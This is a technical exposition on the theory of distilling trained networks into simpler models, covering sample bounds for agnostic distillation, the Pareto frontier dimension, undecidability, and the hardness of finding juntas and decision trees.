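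The method saves labels when learning H′ takes fewer labels than learning H. This can happen even though H′ is richer, because the number of labels also depends on whether the class contains a perfect classifier. If H′ contains one, the number of labels needed to learn it grows like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. If the best model in H still makes errors, the number needed to find it can grow like 1/ε².

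Urner and colleagues prove this for half-spaces using three points on a line, labeled 1, 0 and 1. No half-space classifies all three correctly, so the learner should misclassify the less likely outer point. If the outer points' probabilities differ by only about 2ε, finding the less likely one takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. These samples don't need labels, because a learner who already knows the three labels can count how often each point occurs.

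A learner that could output any function would avoid this problem by memorizing the three labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much memorizing helps when a fixed function outside the class supplies the labels. If any two members of the class disagree on at most K inputs, the number of labels grows like K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on VC dimension and δ. This result doesn't apply to half-spaces, which can disagree on infinitely many inputs. In the two-stage setting, however, a learner free to output any function could stop after learning the rich model. The unlabeled data is needed because the final model must be fast or readable.

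The constants in the proofs are large. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and VC dimension 10 for H′, the guarantee for the two-stage method requires about 100,000 labels, while the lower bound for learning half-spaces directly is about 2,300. The two-stage method provably needs fewer labels only when ε is below about 0.00015. The guarantee also requires about 300 million unlabeled inputs for half-spaces in the plane with ε = 0.01.

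In the experiments, the saving appeared much earlier. Urner and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Their rich class, which compared the shapes of the digits, was much more accurate but very slow to run. With 3,500 labeled images and 55,000 unlabeled ones, the two-stage method produced a linear classifier as good as one trained directly on 20,000 labels. Using a nearest-neighbor rule as the rich model also saved many labels, but the final error was somewhat higher because that rule was less accurate.

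If H can match every model in H′ exactly and the inputs are countable, the theorem on perfect distillation shows that the unlabeled stage needs far fewer inputs. Splitting ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 equally between the two stages gives distillation ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.025, so it needs 738 unlabeled inputs. The number of labels depends on the VC dimension of H′, even if the VC dimension of H is infinite. When H contains no exact match, the unlabeled sample may have to grow like 1/ε², as it did for the three points.

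## How many samples are needed to find the best imperfect match

When no target model matches the source exactly, the distiller has to choose among models that make different mistakes. It can work out which inputs each target model gets wrong, but it needs samples to estimate how often those inputs occur.

The four-bit network from earlier outputs x2 if x1 is 0 and the opposite of x3 if x1 is 1, and the target class is again single-test trees. Suppose x3 always equals x2, and x2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of x1. Then "output x2" is right exactly when x1 is 0, "output the opposite of x3" is right exactly when x1 is 1, and no other single-test tree beats the better of these two. If x1 is 0 on slightly more than 50.5% of inputs, the first rule's error is just over one percentage point lower than the second's. If x1 is 1 that often, the second rule's error is lower by the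 same amount.

With ε = 0.01, the distiller must pick the better rule in both cases, which is the same problem as determining which way a coin is biased. Being right with 95% probability takes about 27,000 samples, whereas in perfect distillation 300 are enough for the same ε and δ on any countable input space. More are needed here because the number of samples with x1 = 0, out of n, varies by about √n/2 through chance alone, while the bias shifts it by only εn/2. The shift exceeds the chance variation once n exceeds 1/ε². The number of samples needed therefore grows as 1/ε², reaching 2.7 million at ε = 0.001.

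Knowing the distribution helps a distiller much more than it helps an ordinary learner. A distiller that knew the distribution would need no samples, only enough computing time to compare the targets. For ordinary learning, *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, fixing the distribution in advance reduces the number of labeled examples needed by only a logarithmic factor.

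The obvious method is to label the samples with the source model and output the target that makes the fewest errors on them. If there are M targets, 2·ln(2M/δ)/ε² samples are enough to bring every target's observed error within ε/2 of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. Single-test trees on four bits compute ten different functions, so the bound for them is about 120,000 samples. For an infinite class with VC dimension d, it takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples, the same as for agnostic learning.

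Near ties matter more to someone who wants to understand the distilled model than to someone who only wants a fast one, because the two rules test different bits even though either will do for speed. Boix-Adserà cites studies which found that, in practice, repeated distillations need a significant amount of data before they consistently produce the same model.

The distiller needs fewer samples when the best targets rarely make mistakes. Suppose one rule errs on 1.5% of inputs and another errs on a separate 0.5%. The gap is still one percentage point, but both rules are correct on the other 98% of inputs, so samples from those inputs add no noise to the comparison. Roughly 500 samples are enough to pick the better rule.

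*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses this effect to replace an ensemble of models that generate text step by step with a single model. The target class contains a model that is always correct, and the ensemble rarely disagrees with it, so the class contains a near match to the ensemble even if it has no exact match. With n unlabeled prompts, the error therefore falls like 1/n, whereas a worst-case agnostic analysis would give only 1/√n.

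### Three possible rates

Ben-David and Ben-David (2011) introduced the Known-Labeling-Classifier-Learning model in *Learning a Classifier When the Labeling Is Known*. The learner receives a labeling function and a random sample of unlabeled inputs, and must output a member of a given class whose error is close to the lowest in that class. The labeling function can be any function, so in the terms used here, this is agnostic distillation with every function in the source class. Ben-David and Ben-David describe the model as a way to measure how much information the inputs carry apart from their labels.

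For every learnable target class, the number of samples needed to find the best imperfect match is either zero, of order 1/ε, or at least of order 1/ε². No class has a rate in between, such as 1/ε^1.5. A simple combinatorial property of the class determines which case applies.

Ashkezari's (2025) master's thesis, *Refining the Sample Complexity of Comparative Learning*, gives a version of this property for any pair of source and target classes. (Ashkezari and Urner (2025) is a conference paper with the same title.) On a finite set of inputs, a target is best under every distribution if it errs only where every other target also errs. The number of samples needed depends on whether every source model has such a target on every finite set.

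If it does, and the input space is countable, the algorithm for perfect distillation works with one change. The distiller again takes a finite set that contains all its samples, but now outputs the target that is best on this set. The output can do worse than another target only outside the set, so ln(1/δ)/ε samples are enough, as before.

An exact match is therefore not necessary for the fast rate. For example, suppose the source is parity on binary strings and the targets are finite lookup tables that must output 0 on every string starting with 1. For each length above 1, every table is wrong on half of the strings that start with 1. But on strings up to any given length, one table errs only where the restriction forces it to, so 300 samples still suffice for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

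Ashkezari shows that if some source model has no best target on some finite set, the classes contain a "mutual star". This is a set of k inputs on which no target fully matches the source, but for each input, some target errs only there. For the four-bit network and single-test trees, the inputs 0000, 0110 and 1000 form a mutual star. The network outputs 0, 1 and 1 on them. The rule "always 1" errs only on the first, "output x1" only on the second, and "output x2" only on the third.

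Suppose one of the k inputs has a probability slightly more than ε below that of the others, which are all equally likely. To come within ε of the lowest error, the distiller has to find the least likely input and output a target that errs only there. This is equivalent to finding the least likely face of a weighted die from its rolls. Ben-David and Ben-David had proved that this takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/(kε²) rolls, so Ashkezari's problem needs at least that many samples when ε is below 1/k.

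The property takes a simpler form in the original model, where the source can be any function. On every input where members of the target class disagree with each other, some target agrees with the source, so a best target would have to agree with the source on all such inputs. Best targets therefore always exist exactly when the class shatters every finite set of these inputs.

A class with finite VC dimension can do this only if its members disagree on finitely many inputs and it contains every labeling of them. The distiller can then work out the best target without any samples. Every other class with finite VC dimension has some source function that requires at least on the order of 1/ε² samples. Half-spaces are in this group, and so are depth-2 trees on four bits, which disagree on all 16 inputs but have VC dimension 6, so they can't produce every labeling. The middle case, 1/ε, occurs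 only for classes with infinite VC dimension, such as the finite lookup tables of the previous section.

These rates are for the worst-case source function. A particular network may be much easier to distill, for instance if the target class contains it.

### The cost of having to output a member of the class

A learner that can output any function sometimes needs fewer examples, even if it doesn't know the labels in advance. *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) studies learners that see examples labeled by a fixed but unknown function. It shows that, for every d, some classes of VC dimension d need only about d/ε examples in this setting and others need on the order of d/ε², so the VC dimension no longer determines the rate. For some classes, about d/ε examples are enough if the learner can output any function, but a learner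 that must output a member of the class, as a distiller always must, needs on the order of d/ε².

Memorizing the labels avoids the need for extra samples here, as it did for the three labeled points in the previous section. Ashkezari's smallest example has two inputs, labeled 0 and 1, and two targets, "always 0" and "always 1". For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a learner that memorizes the labels needs 299 samples. A distiller that already knows both labels but must output one of the two constants needs about 27,000 samples to learn which input is more common.

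Memorizing stops helping when there are many inputs. Ben-David and Urner's lower bound for this case uses a space of at least 1/ε³ inputs, or a million for ε = 0.01. One constant function gives the correct label for slightly more than half of them. The learner rarely sees the same input twice, so the labels look like tosses of a slightly biased coin. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, even if it can output any function. The same is true for every class whose members can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs.

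Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who bound the value of memorizing when members of the class disagree on at most K inputs, also look for the right multiple of 1/ε² when there is no such limit. Their lower bound uses the largest number of arbitrarily large groups of inputs that the class can label group by group in every possible way. Their upper bound uses the smallest VC dimension the class can have after changing each member on a bounded number of inputs. Whether these two numbers are always equal is an open question. Both bounds are for learners that don't know the labels and can output anything, so they don't determine how many samples distillation needs.

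### Many comparisons at once

Choosing between two rules takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, but a target model can combine many such choices. Boix-Adserà constructs a case in which each choice has to be made separately. The construction has 2m inputs, grouped into m pairs, and a source function that always outputs 0. Each target outputs 1 on one input from every pair and 0 on the other, so there are 2^m targets, and each disagrees with the source on m inputs.

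In every pair, the distribution gives one input probability (1 − α)/(2m) and the other (1 + α)/(2m). The best target is wrong on the less likely input in each pair, for a total error of (1 − α)/2. Each pair where the distiller chooses the wrong input adds α/m to the error. If the less likely inputs are chosen at random, samples from one pair provide no information about which input is less likely in another.

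The proof sets α = 70ε and considers a distiller with at most m/(20,000ε²) samples. On average over the random choices, its error is at least 2ε above the lowest possible. This excess is at most 70ε, so it exceeds ε with probability at least 1/70. The distiller therefore needs at least m/(20,000ε²) samples for ε up to 1/100 and δ below 1/70. Boix-Adserà states the theorem for δ up to 1/2, but the proof doesn't cover the larger values.

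Because of its constant, the bound understates how many samples the construction requires. For 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 500 samples. The best strategy is to err on the input that appears less often in each pair. With α = 0.044, this strategy needs about 290 samples per pair to reduce its average excess error to 1%, or about 290,000 in total.

Perfect distillation needs no samples when the input space is finite, so the same 2,000 inputs would require none if an exact match existed. The number of samples needed to find the best imperfect match can't grow faster than m/ε², apart from a constant factor and the term for δ, because the VC dimension is never larger than m, the number of inputs.

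With infinitely many pairs, no finite number of samples is enough. Whatever number the distiller draws, we can restrict the distribution to the first m pairs and choose m large enough that the distiller fails. Ben-David and Ben-David had already shown that no finite number is enough for some target classes. In the setting of *Comparative Learning*, the learner can output any function, so it could solve this problem trivially by outputting "always 0". Ashkezari uses a similar construction to prove that requiring the learner to output a member of the target class can by itself make a learnable problem unlearnable.

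### Ignoring targets that can never be best

The goal is to find a quantity that can be computed from the two classes and that determines how many samples are needed when the number is neither zero nor infinite. Boix-Adserà first removes the source model from the problem. For a source f and a target g, the error pattern f ⊕ g (⊕ means "exclusive or") is the function that outputs 1 where f and g differ and 0 where they agree. The error of g is the probability that its error pattern outputs 1, so distilling f into the target class takes exactly as many samples as distilling the "always 0" function into the class of error patterns. A source class with many members requires as many samples as the member that needs the most.

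Next, the distiller can discard some targets. One target dominates another if it errs only on inputs where the other also errs. It is then at least as good under every distribution, so the distiller never has to output the dominated one. Economists call the options that remain the Pareto frontier.

The table shows the error patterns of single-test trees for the four-bit network. It leaves out x4, which the network ignores, so each column is a setting of x1, x2 and x3, and a 1 marks an error. (The row for "always 0" is also the network's own output, because that rule errs exactly where the network outputs 1.)

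| Target | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| not x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| not x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | not x3 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x2 |
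| not x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The rule "not x3" dominates "not x2" because it errs on only two inputs, and "not x2" errs on both of these and four more. Likewise, x2 dominates x3. Removing the two dominated rules leaves six. "Always 0" errs on twice as many inputs as x2, but it is the only rule that is right on both 000 and 111, so it would be the best choice if only these two inputs occurred, with equal probability.

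All eight rules together have VC dimension 3, because they produce every labeling of the inputs 001, 010 and 100. The six rules on the frontier are too few to produce all eight labelings of three inputs, so the frontier's VC dimension is 2.

To define the VC dimension of the Pareto frontier, Boix-Adserà considers, for each source model, every set of targets that dominates all other targets, and takes the smallest VC dimension among the corresponding sets of error patterns. The dimension, p, is the largest of these values over all source models. When ε is below 1/40 and δ is below 1/20, C·(p + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples are enough for agnostic distillation, where C is a constant. The distiller discards the dominated targets and picks the remaining one with the fewest errors on its sample.

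The drop in VC dimension can be much larger than from 3 to 2. The finite lookup tables of the previous section have infinite VC dimension. But if the source is parity, the tables that are correct on all strings up to length L, for L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, dominate all the others. Each makes only errors that the one before it also makes. Here p is 1, because a nested family like this can't shatter two inputs. Shattering them would require one table that errs only on the first and another that errs only on the second.

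In the paired construction, every target errs on exactly m inputs, so no target dominates another. In this case, p equals m, which is the VC dimension of the whole class, and the upper and lower bounds match up to constants.

In other cases, the bound is too high. The lookup tables need on the order of 1/ε samples, not 1/ε². If the target class contains the source model, that model dominates every other model in the class and p is 0. No samples are needed then, but the bound still includes a ln(1/δ)/ε² term.

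Ashkezari independently uses the VC dimension of the error patterns, without discarding any targets, and calls it the "one-sided mutual graph dimension". With two labels, it equals the VC dimension of the target class for every source, but with more labels it can be smaller. For example, if the source always outputs 0 and the targets output only 1s and 2s, every target is wrong on every input, so the dimension is 0 no matter how many functions the target class contains.

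### A frontier that is infinitely complex and costs nothing

The VC dimension of the frontier would be a complete answer if it also gave a lower bound, but Boix-Adserà found a counterexample. The inputs form three rows, A, B and C, each numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the input space is {1, 2, 3} × ℕ. The source always outputs 0, and there are two kinds of target:

- For every nonempty finite set S of numbers, one target outputs 1 on the inputs in row A whose numbers are in S, and also on one input in row B, whose number is the size of S.
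- For every number j, one target outputs 1 only on input j of row C.

No target dominates another. Targets of the second kind each err on a different input, and none of these is an input where the first kind errs. For two targets of the first kind, one could dominate the other only if its set S were strictly inside the other's. The sets would then have different sizes, so the two targets would err on different inputs in row B. (The published version lets the number in row B vary freely. Smaller sets then dominate larger ones, and the frontier has a small VC dimension. Tying the number to the size of S repairs the argument.)

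The frontier is therefore the whole class. It shatters the first m inputs of row A for every m, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a distiller can ignore row A. As with the functions 1(x = j) in the previous section, it can pick j at random from 1 to 2,000 and output the second kind of target for that j. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this works without samples.

The frontier's VC dimension counts every target that could be best under some distribution, even if a much simpler set always contains a target that is nearly as good. Ashkezari's test gives a better bound here. On any finite set of inputs, some target of the second kind makes no errors, so there is no mutual star and the number of samples needed is at most of order 1/ε.

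### Why no dimension like VC can settle the question

Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that agnostic distillation is equivalent to the expectation-maximization problem, or EMX (unrelated to the statistical algorithm with a similar name). The continuum hypothesis result in the previous section is about EMX, and comes from *Learnability can be undecidable*, published by Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues in 2019. An EMX learner receives a family of sets and random points from an unknown distribution. It must output a set from the family whose probability is within ε of the highest in the family.

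We can turn distillation into EMX by replacing each target with the set of inputs on which it agrees with the source. The target with the lowest error then corresponds to the set with the highest probability. We can turn EMX into distillation by using a source that always outputs 1 and replacing each set with the function that outputs 1 inside it and 0 outside.

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues proved that no dimension "of finite character" can characterize EMX, so none can characterize agnostic distillation either, by the equivalence. A dimension has finite character if a first-order formula about individual inputs and individual members of the class can express whether the dimension is at least a given value. VC dimension has this property. For example, three inputs and eight functions that label them in all eight ways are enough to prove that it is at least 3.

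The proof uses the family of all finite subsets of the real line. As in the previous section's example, whether a finite sample is enough depends on how many real numbers there are. The truth of statements of finite character about the family doesn't depend on that number. If a dimension defined by such statements determined whether a finite sample is enough, then ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, would settle that question, which is provably impossible.

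Ashkezari illustrates the problem with two target classes for the source "always 1" on the real line. The first class contains the functions that output 1 on only finitely many points, and the second adds "always 1" itself. Both classes produce the same labelings on any finite set of inputs. The second needs no samples, because the distiller can return the source. For the first, ZFC doesn't determine whether any finite number of samples suffices.

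A second obstacle, which doesn't depend on set theory, is that adding functions to a class can make distillation easier or harder, though it can never lower the class's VC dimension. In the construction with infinitely many pairs, distillation needs no samples when the class has a single target. Adding all the other targets makes distillation impossible, and adding "always 0" as well makes it possible again with no samples. Unlike the VC dimension of the target class, the Pareto frontier accounts for these changes.

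The same difficulties occur in ordinary learning if the learner must output a member of the class. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* gives problems for which ZFC doesn't determine whether such a learner exists, and shows that adding functions to a class can make this kind of learning possible or impossible. These undecidable problems have infinitely many labels. With two labels, ordinary learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, but Ashkezari's example shows that distillation can still be undecidable.

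The impossibility result doesn't affect the upper bound from the Pareto frontier or any other one-sided bound. It also allows characterizations that don't have finite character, and ones that apply only to some input spaces. The argument needs an uncountable input space, so it doesn't rule out a VC-like dimension for countable input spaces, such as the set of all inputs a computer can represent.

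When the input space is countable, whether any finite number of samples is enough depends only on the labelings that the target class produces on finite sets. If two target classes produce the same labelings on every finite set, a distiller for one can also distill into the other. It uses ln(1/δ)/ε extra samples to find a finite set that contains all but ε of the probability, then replaces its output with a function from the second class that agrees with it on that set. This adds at most ε to the error.

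Ashkezari's star criterion also uses only finite sets. For a known source model on countable inputs, it separates the cases that need at most on the order of 1/ε samples from those that need at least 1/ε². It doesn't give the exact number in the slow cases. The lower bound from a star shrinks as the star grows, and the best general upper bounds depend on VC dimensions that can be far too high. Ashkezari leaves a full characterization of the rates as an open problem.

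## What it costs to find juntas and decision trees from examples or queries

The sample bounds above don't limit computing time. For juntas and decision trees, a few thousand samples are often enough, and computing time is the main constraint. Distilling is never harder than learning, so the running times of the best learners are the baseline for a distillation algorithm to improve on.

### Juntas from random examples

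Suppose a function of d = 100 bits depends on only k = 5 of them. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five bits and 2³² truth tables for each choice. By the counting argument for finite classes, about 4,500 labeled examples are enough for an error of 1% with 99% probability. The obvious algorithm goes through all 75 million subsets and rejects a subset when two examples agree on its five bits but have different labels. For fixed k, the number of subsets grows like d^k, and so does the running time.

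Monotone juntas are much easier to find. A function is monotone if changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. On uniform inputs, every relevant bit of a monotone junta is correlated with the output, so a learner can test the bits one at a time. For example, the AND of five bits outputs 1 on one input in 16 when x1 is 1, and never when x1 is 0. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a running time polynomial in d and 2^k for monotone juntas.

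This shortcut fails for parity. On uniform inputs, any four bits of a five-bit parity give no information about its output, so a subset with four of the right bits looks no better than one with none.

Without noise, Gaussian elimination can also learn parity, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2. It solves a hundred such equations in about a million steps. But if 10% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 100 examples is free of errors only about one time in 38,000, and this chance shrinks exponentially as d grows. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns k-bit parities from noisy examples in time d^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. The standard conjecture is that learning juntas from noisy data takes time d^Ω(k), where the exponent is at least a constant times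 k.

Researchers have reduced that constant. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) surveys algorithms that learn from noise-free uniform examples. The first to beat brute force takes about d^(ωk/(ω+1)) time, where n^ω is roughly the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices. With ω at about 2.37, the exponent is 0.70k. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 2.25, a result listed in Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. That lowers the exponent to 0.69k, and the smallest possible value, ω = 2, would lower it only to 0.67k. An algorithm by Gregory Valiant (not the Valiant who founded PAC learning) tolerates noise and takes about d^(0.8k) time.

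*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026) reports that brute force is still the best known method for arbitrary input distributions. The paper also gives evidence that no algorithm can do much better, even if the labels are noise-free and the algorithm can output any program. This evidence assumes that "learning with errors" takes exponential time. Learning with errors is the problem of solving linear equations modulo a whole number when the right-hand sides contain small random errors, and much of modern cryptography relies on its difficulty. Under this assumption, for k between roughly log log d and log d, the exponent in the running time must be at least on the order of k/(log k · log log d).

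### A proof for algorithms that use only averages

Blum and colleagues proved the d^Ω(k) barrier for the statistical query model in 1994, as Boix-Adserà notes, but nobody has proved it for all algorithms. In the statistical query model, the learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Many practical methods roughly fit this model, including gradient descent on large batches, but Gaussian elimination doesn't because it depends on the exact label of each example.

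The proof uses the fact that any two different parities are uncorrelated on uniform inputs. The answer to a query depends on the hidden parity only through a single correlation, and the squares of a query's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore change the answer by more than τ. For all the others, the answer that random labels would give is accurate to within τ, so the learner gets no information about which of them is hidden.

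With τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 75 million five-bit parities, so the learner may need about 7,500 queries. With a smaller τ, each query could rule out more, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. In general, the number of queries times 1/τ² must be about as large as the number of candidate parities, which grows like d^k.

### Distilling a junta with queries

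A distiller can run the network on inputs of its choice, which makes juntas much easier to find. With d = 100 and k = 5, a simple procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a random input, then make a second one by redrawing every bit except those already known to be relevant. Run the network on both, and repeat with new pairs until the outputs differ.
2. List the bits where the two inputs differ. Change half of them in the first input to match the second, and run the network on the result. This new input gives a different output from one of the original two, so keep that pair, which differs in only about half as many bits. After at most seven rounds, the pair differs in a single bit, which must be relevant.
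3. Return to step 1 until there are five relevant bits. Then run the network once for each of their 32 settings to fill in the truth table.

For the four-bit network, step 1 might produce 0110, with output 1, and 1011, with output 0. These differ in the first, second and fourth bits. Changing only the first bit of 0110 gives 1110, where the output is 0, so x1 is relevant.

Step 1 can take many attempts, because a junta can be nearly constant. For example, the AND of five bits outputs 1 on only one input in 32. As long as some relevant bit has not been found, a random pair gives different outputs with probability at least 1/32. With 99% probability, 400 pairs are enough to find all five bits, and the whole procedure takes fewer than 900 queries.

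Boix-Adserà uses a better bound, proved by Bshouty and Costa in 2016, on the order of k·log d + 2^k·log(1/δ) queries. The first term covers the binary searches, and the second covers the random inputs needed to find rare outputs. With k = 5, d = 100 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01, the terms are 5·log₂(100) ≈ 33 and 32·ln(100) ≈ 147, for a total of about 180 queries, up to a constant factor. The probability that 147 random inputs all miss the single case where the AND outputs 1 is just under 1%.

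The resulting junta matches the network on every input, so the distiller needs no samples and the input distribution doesn't matter.

With a million input bits instead of 100, the number of five-bit subsets rises from 75 million to about 8 × 10²⁷, while the query bound rises only from about 180 to about 250. With 100 bits, queries save only a modest amount of total computation. If one run of the network takes a million operations, 180 queries take 180 million. Brute force takes on the order of a billion, since it tests up to 75 million subsets and about ten examples are usually enough to reject a wrong one.

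The 2^k term is unavoidable because two juntas can differ in a single row of the truth table, so a learner has to check every row to tell them apart. With k = 30 relevant bits, that is about a billion queries.

Distillation doesn't remove the work of finding the relevant bits, since somebody had to train the network first. But for juntas, the division of labor that Boix-Adserà proposes works for computing time as well as samples.

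### Networks that match a junta only on the data

The query method requires a network that computes a junta on all inputs. A trained network may match a simple rule only on inputs like those in its training data, and then finding that rule can become hard again.

Suppose a network outputs the OR of four bits, and the only inputs that occur are 0000, 1100, 0110 and 0011. The network depends on all four bits, and the procedure above would report all four. But on these inputs, "x2 or x3" gives the same outputs as the network. No single bit is enough, because each bit is 0 on at least one of the three nonzero inputs, and any function of that bit alone would give the same output on that input as on 0000.

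We can view each bit as a vertex of a graph and each nonzero input as an edge between the two bits that are 1. The example is then a chain, 1–2–3–4. A set of bits is enough for a perfect match exactly when it is a vertex cover, meaning that it contains at least one end of every edge. Here {2, 3} is a smallest vertex cover. Finding a smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Finding the fewest bits needed to match a network on its data is therefore NP-hard too, even when the network is just an OR and the distiller knows exactly which inputs occur.

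Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing*, use the same construction but allow any number of 1s in each input, which turns vertex cover into the more general problem Set Cover. Their distiller receives a circuit for the function and a program that generates the inputs. They conclude that, under an assumption discussed below, it can't find a k-junta with error below about 1/d in time d^o(k), so the trivial search through all subsets is close to the best possible.

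### Decision trees from examples

A decision tree with 2^k leaves can compute any k-junta, so a method that learns all trees with s leaves also learns all juntas with k = log₂ s. The d^Ω(k) barrier for juntas therefore becomes d^Ω(log s) for trees, and Blum and colleagues' proof for statistical queries also applies to trees.

An algorithm that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989 comes close to this limit, running in time d^O(log s). In a tree with s leaves, one of the two subtrees below the root has at most s/2 of them. The algorithm therefore tries each bit as the root and calls itself on the examples on one side of the split, with a budget of s/2. If that succeeds, it keeps the result and calls itself on the other side with the full budget of s. It never needs to undo a choice, because the examples on the other side still fit some tree with at most s leaves, whichever bit is at the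 root. The budget can halve only log₂ s times before it reaches a single leaf, and each halving multiplies the work by a factor polynomial in d.

The output tree can be much larger than the best one, since one side of every split keeps the full budget. With 100 bits and a budget of 16 leaves, the recursion allows up to about 4 million leaves, too many for a person to read.

Requiring a tree of size s makes the problem harder. The standard approach uses dynamic programming to find the smallest tree that fits the examples, which takes time 2^O(d). Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, report that no faster algorithm was known for general s, even with queries.

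The result based on learning with errors suggests that the d^O(log s) running time is nearly optimal for random examples. For trees with about d leaves, it gives a lower bound whose exponent is on the order of log d/(log log d)², while the running time of Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm has an exponent on the order of log d. The lower bound holds even if the learner can output any program instead of a tree.

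### Decision trees from queries

If inputs are uniform, queries bring the running time close to polynomial. Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan found an algorithm in 2022 that, for a fixed error, outputs a tree of size s in time poly(d)·s^O(log log s). The exponent of d no longer depends on s. With d = 1,000 and s = 1,024, d^(log₂ s) is 10³⁰ and s^(log₂ log₂ s) is about 10¹⁰, though this comparison is rough because it ignores the constants hidden in the exponents.

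The algorithm uses each bit's influence, the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input. In the four-bit network, x1, x2 and x3 each have influence 1/2 and x4 has influence 0. A learner with queries can estimate a bit's influence by flipping it and comparing outputs. For a tree with s leaves, the bits' influences sum to at most log₂ s, so only a few bits can have a large influence. Blanc and colleagues showed that some accurate tree of the required size tests only influential bits at every node, so the search can try a short list of bits at each node instead of all d.

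Queries still help under arbitrary distributions if the output doesn't have to be a tree. Koch and colleagues list polynomial-time query algorithms that learn any small decision tree but output a polynomial, or a formula with three layers of ANDs and ORs. Either might be enough for someone who only needs a fast replacement, but producing a small tree is the hard part.

### Why finding the smallest tree is NP-hard

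Koch and colleagues proved in 2023 that it is NP-hard to find a tree of size s under arbitrary distributions, even with queries. Their proof reduces vertex cover to this problem. For a graph with n vertices, they define a function IsEdge of n bits, one per vertex, that outputs 1 when exactly two bits are 1 and an edge joins the two corresponding vertices. For the chain 1–2–3–4, it outputs 1 on 1100, 0110 and 0011, and 0 on the other 13 inputs.

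In any tree that computes IsEdge, the bits tested on the all-zeros input's path form a vertex cover. If the path tested neither x1 nor x2, then the edge 1100 would reach the same leaf as 0000 and get the wrong output. The same applies to every other edge. Conversely, we can build a small tree from a small cover by testing its vertices one after another and, whenever one of them is 1, looking for its neighbor.

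Suppose the graph has n vertices and m edges, and its smallest cover has k vertices. If we count only internal nodes, the smallest tree has at least k + m nodes and at most k + m + mn. The mn term comes from checking that all the other bits are 0, and it can be too large for these bounds to distinguish a smaller cover from a larger one. For a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges, the upper bound is 15,210 nodes if the smallest cover has 60 vertices, and the lower bound is 216 nodes if it has 66.

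To fix this, Koch and colleagues add ℓ extra copies of every bit and require all copies of an edge's two endpoints to be 1. The lower and upper bounds on tree size become (ℓ + 1)(k + m) and (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn. With ℓ = 30,000, a cover of 60 vertices guarantees a tree with at most 6,315,210 nodes, while if the smallest cover has 66 vertices, every tree has at least 6,480,216 nodes. An algorithm that finds the smallest tree would therefore distinguish the two cases. Even approximating the smallest vertex cover to within some constant factor slightly above 1 is NP-hard.

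This covers trees that are right on every input, but a learner only has to be right on most inputs from its distribution. On uniform inputs, a tree that always outputs 0 would be good enough for IsEdge on this graph, because a random 100-bit input represents an edge with probability of about 10⁻²⁸. Koch and colleagues instead use a distribution on a small set of inputs that still forces the tree to be large. For plain IsEdge, this set contains the all-zeros input, the inputs that represent edges, and the inputs made by changing one of an edge's two 1s to 0. For the chain, the set has eight inputs. If they are equally likely, a tree with error below 1/8 is right on all of them, and the argument about the all-zeros path applies again.

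The result also holds for learners that may make a fixed percentage of errors, however large the graph is, because covering all but a small fraction of the edges is also hard.

### Why access to the weights doesn't help in general

Earlier proofs that learning from random examples is hard used functions that encode the answer to a hard problem, such as the OR of the bits in a smallest set cover. A query learner could find those bits immediately by testing inputs with a single 1. In these proofs, answering the learner's queries would also require solving the hard problem first.

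IsEdge and its version with copies depend only on the graph's list of edges, so they are easy to compute and a program can answer every query. Koch and colleagues note that their theorem holds even if the learner receives complete descriptions of the function and the distribution, and even if the function's description is a decision tree.

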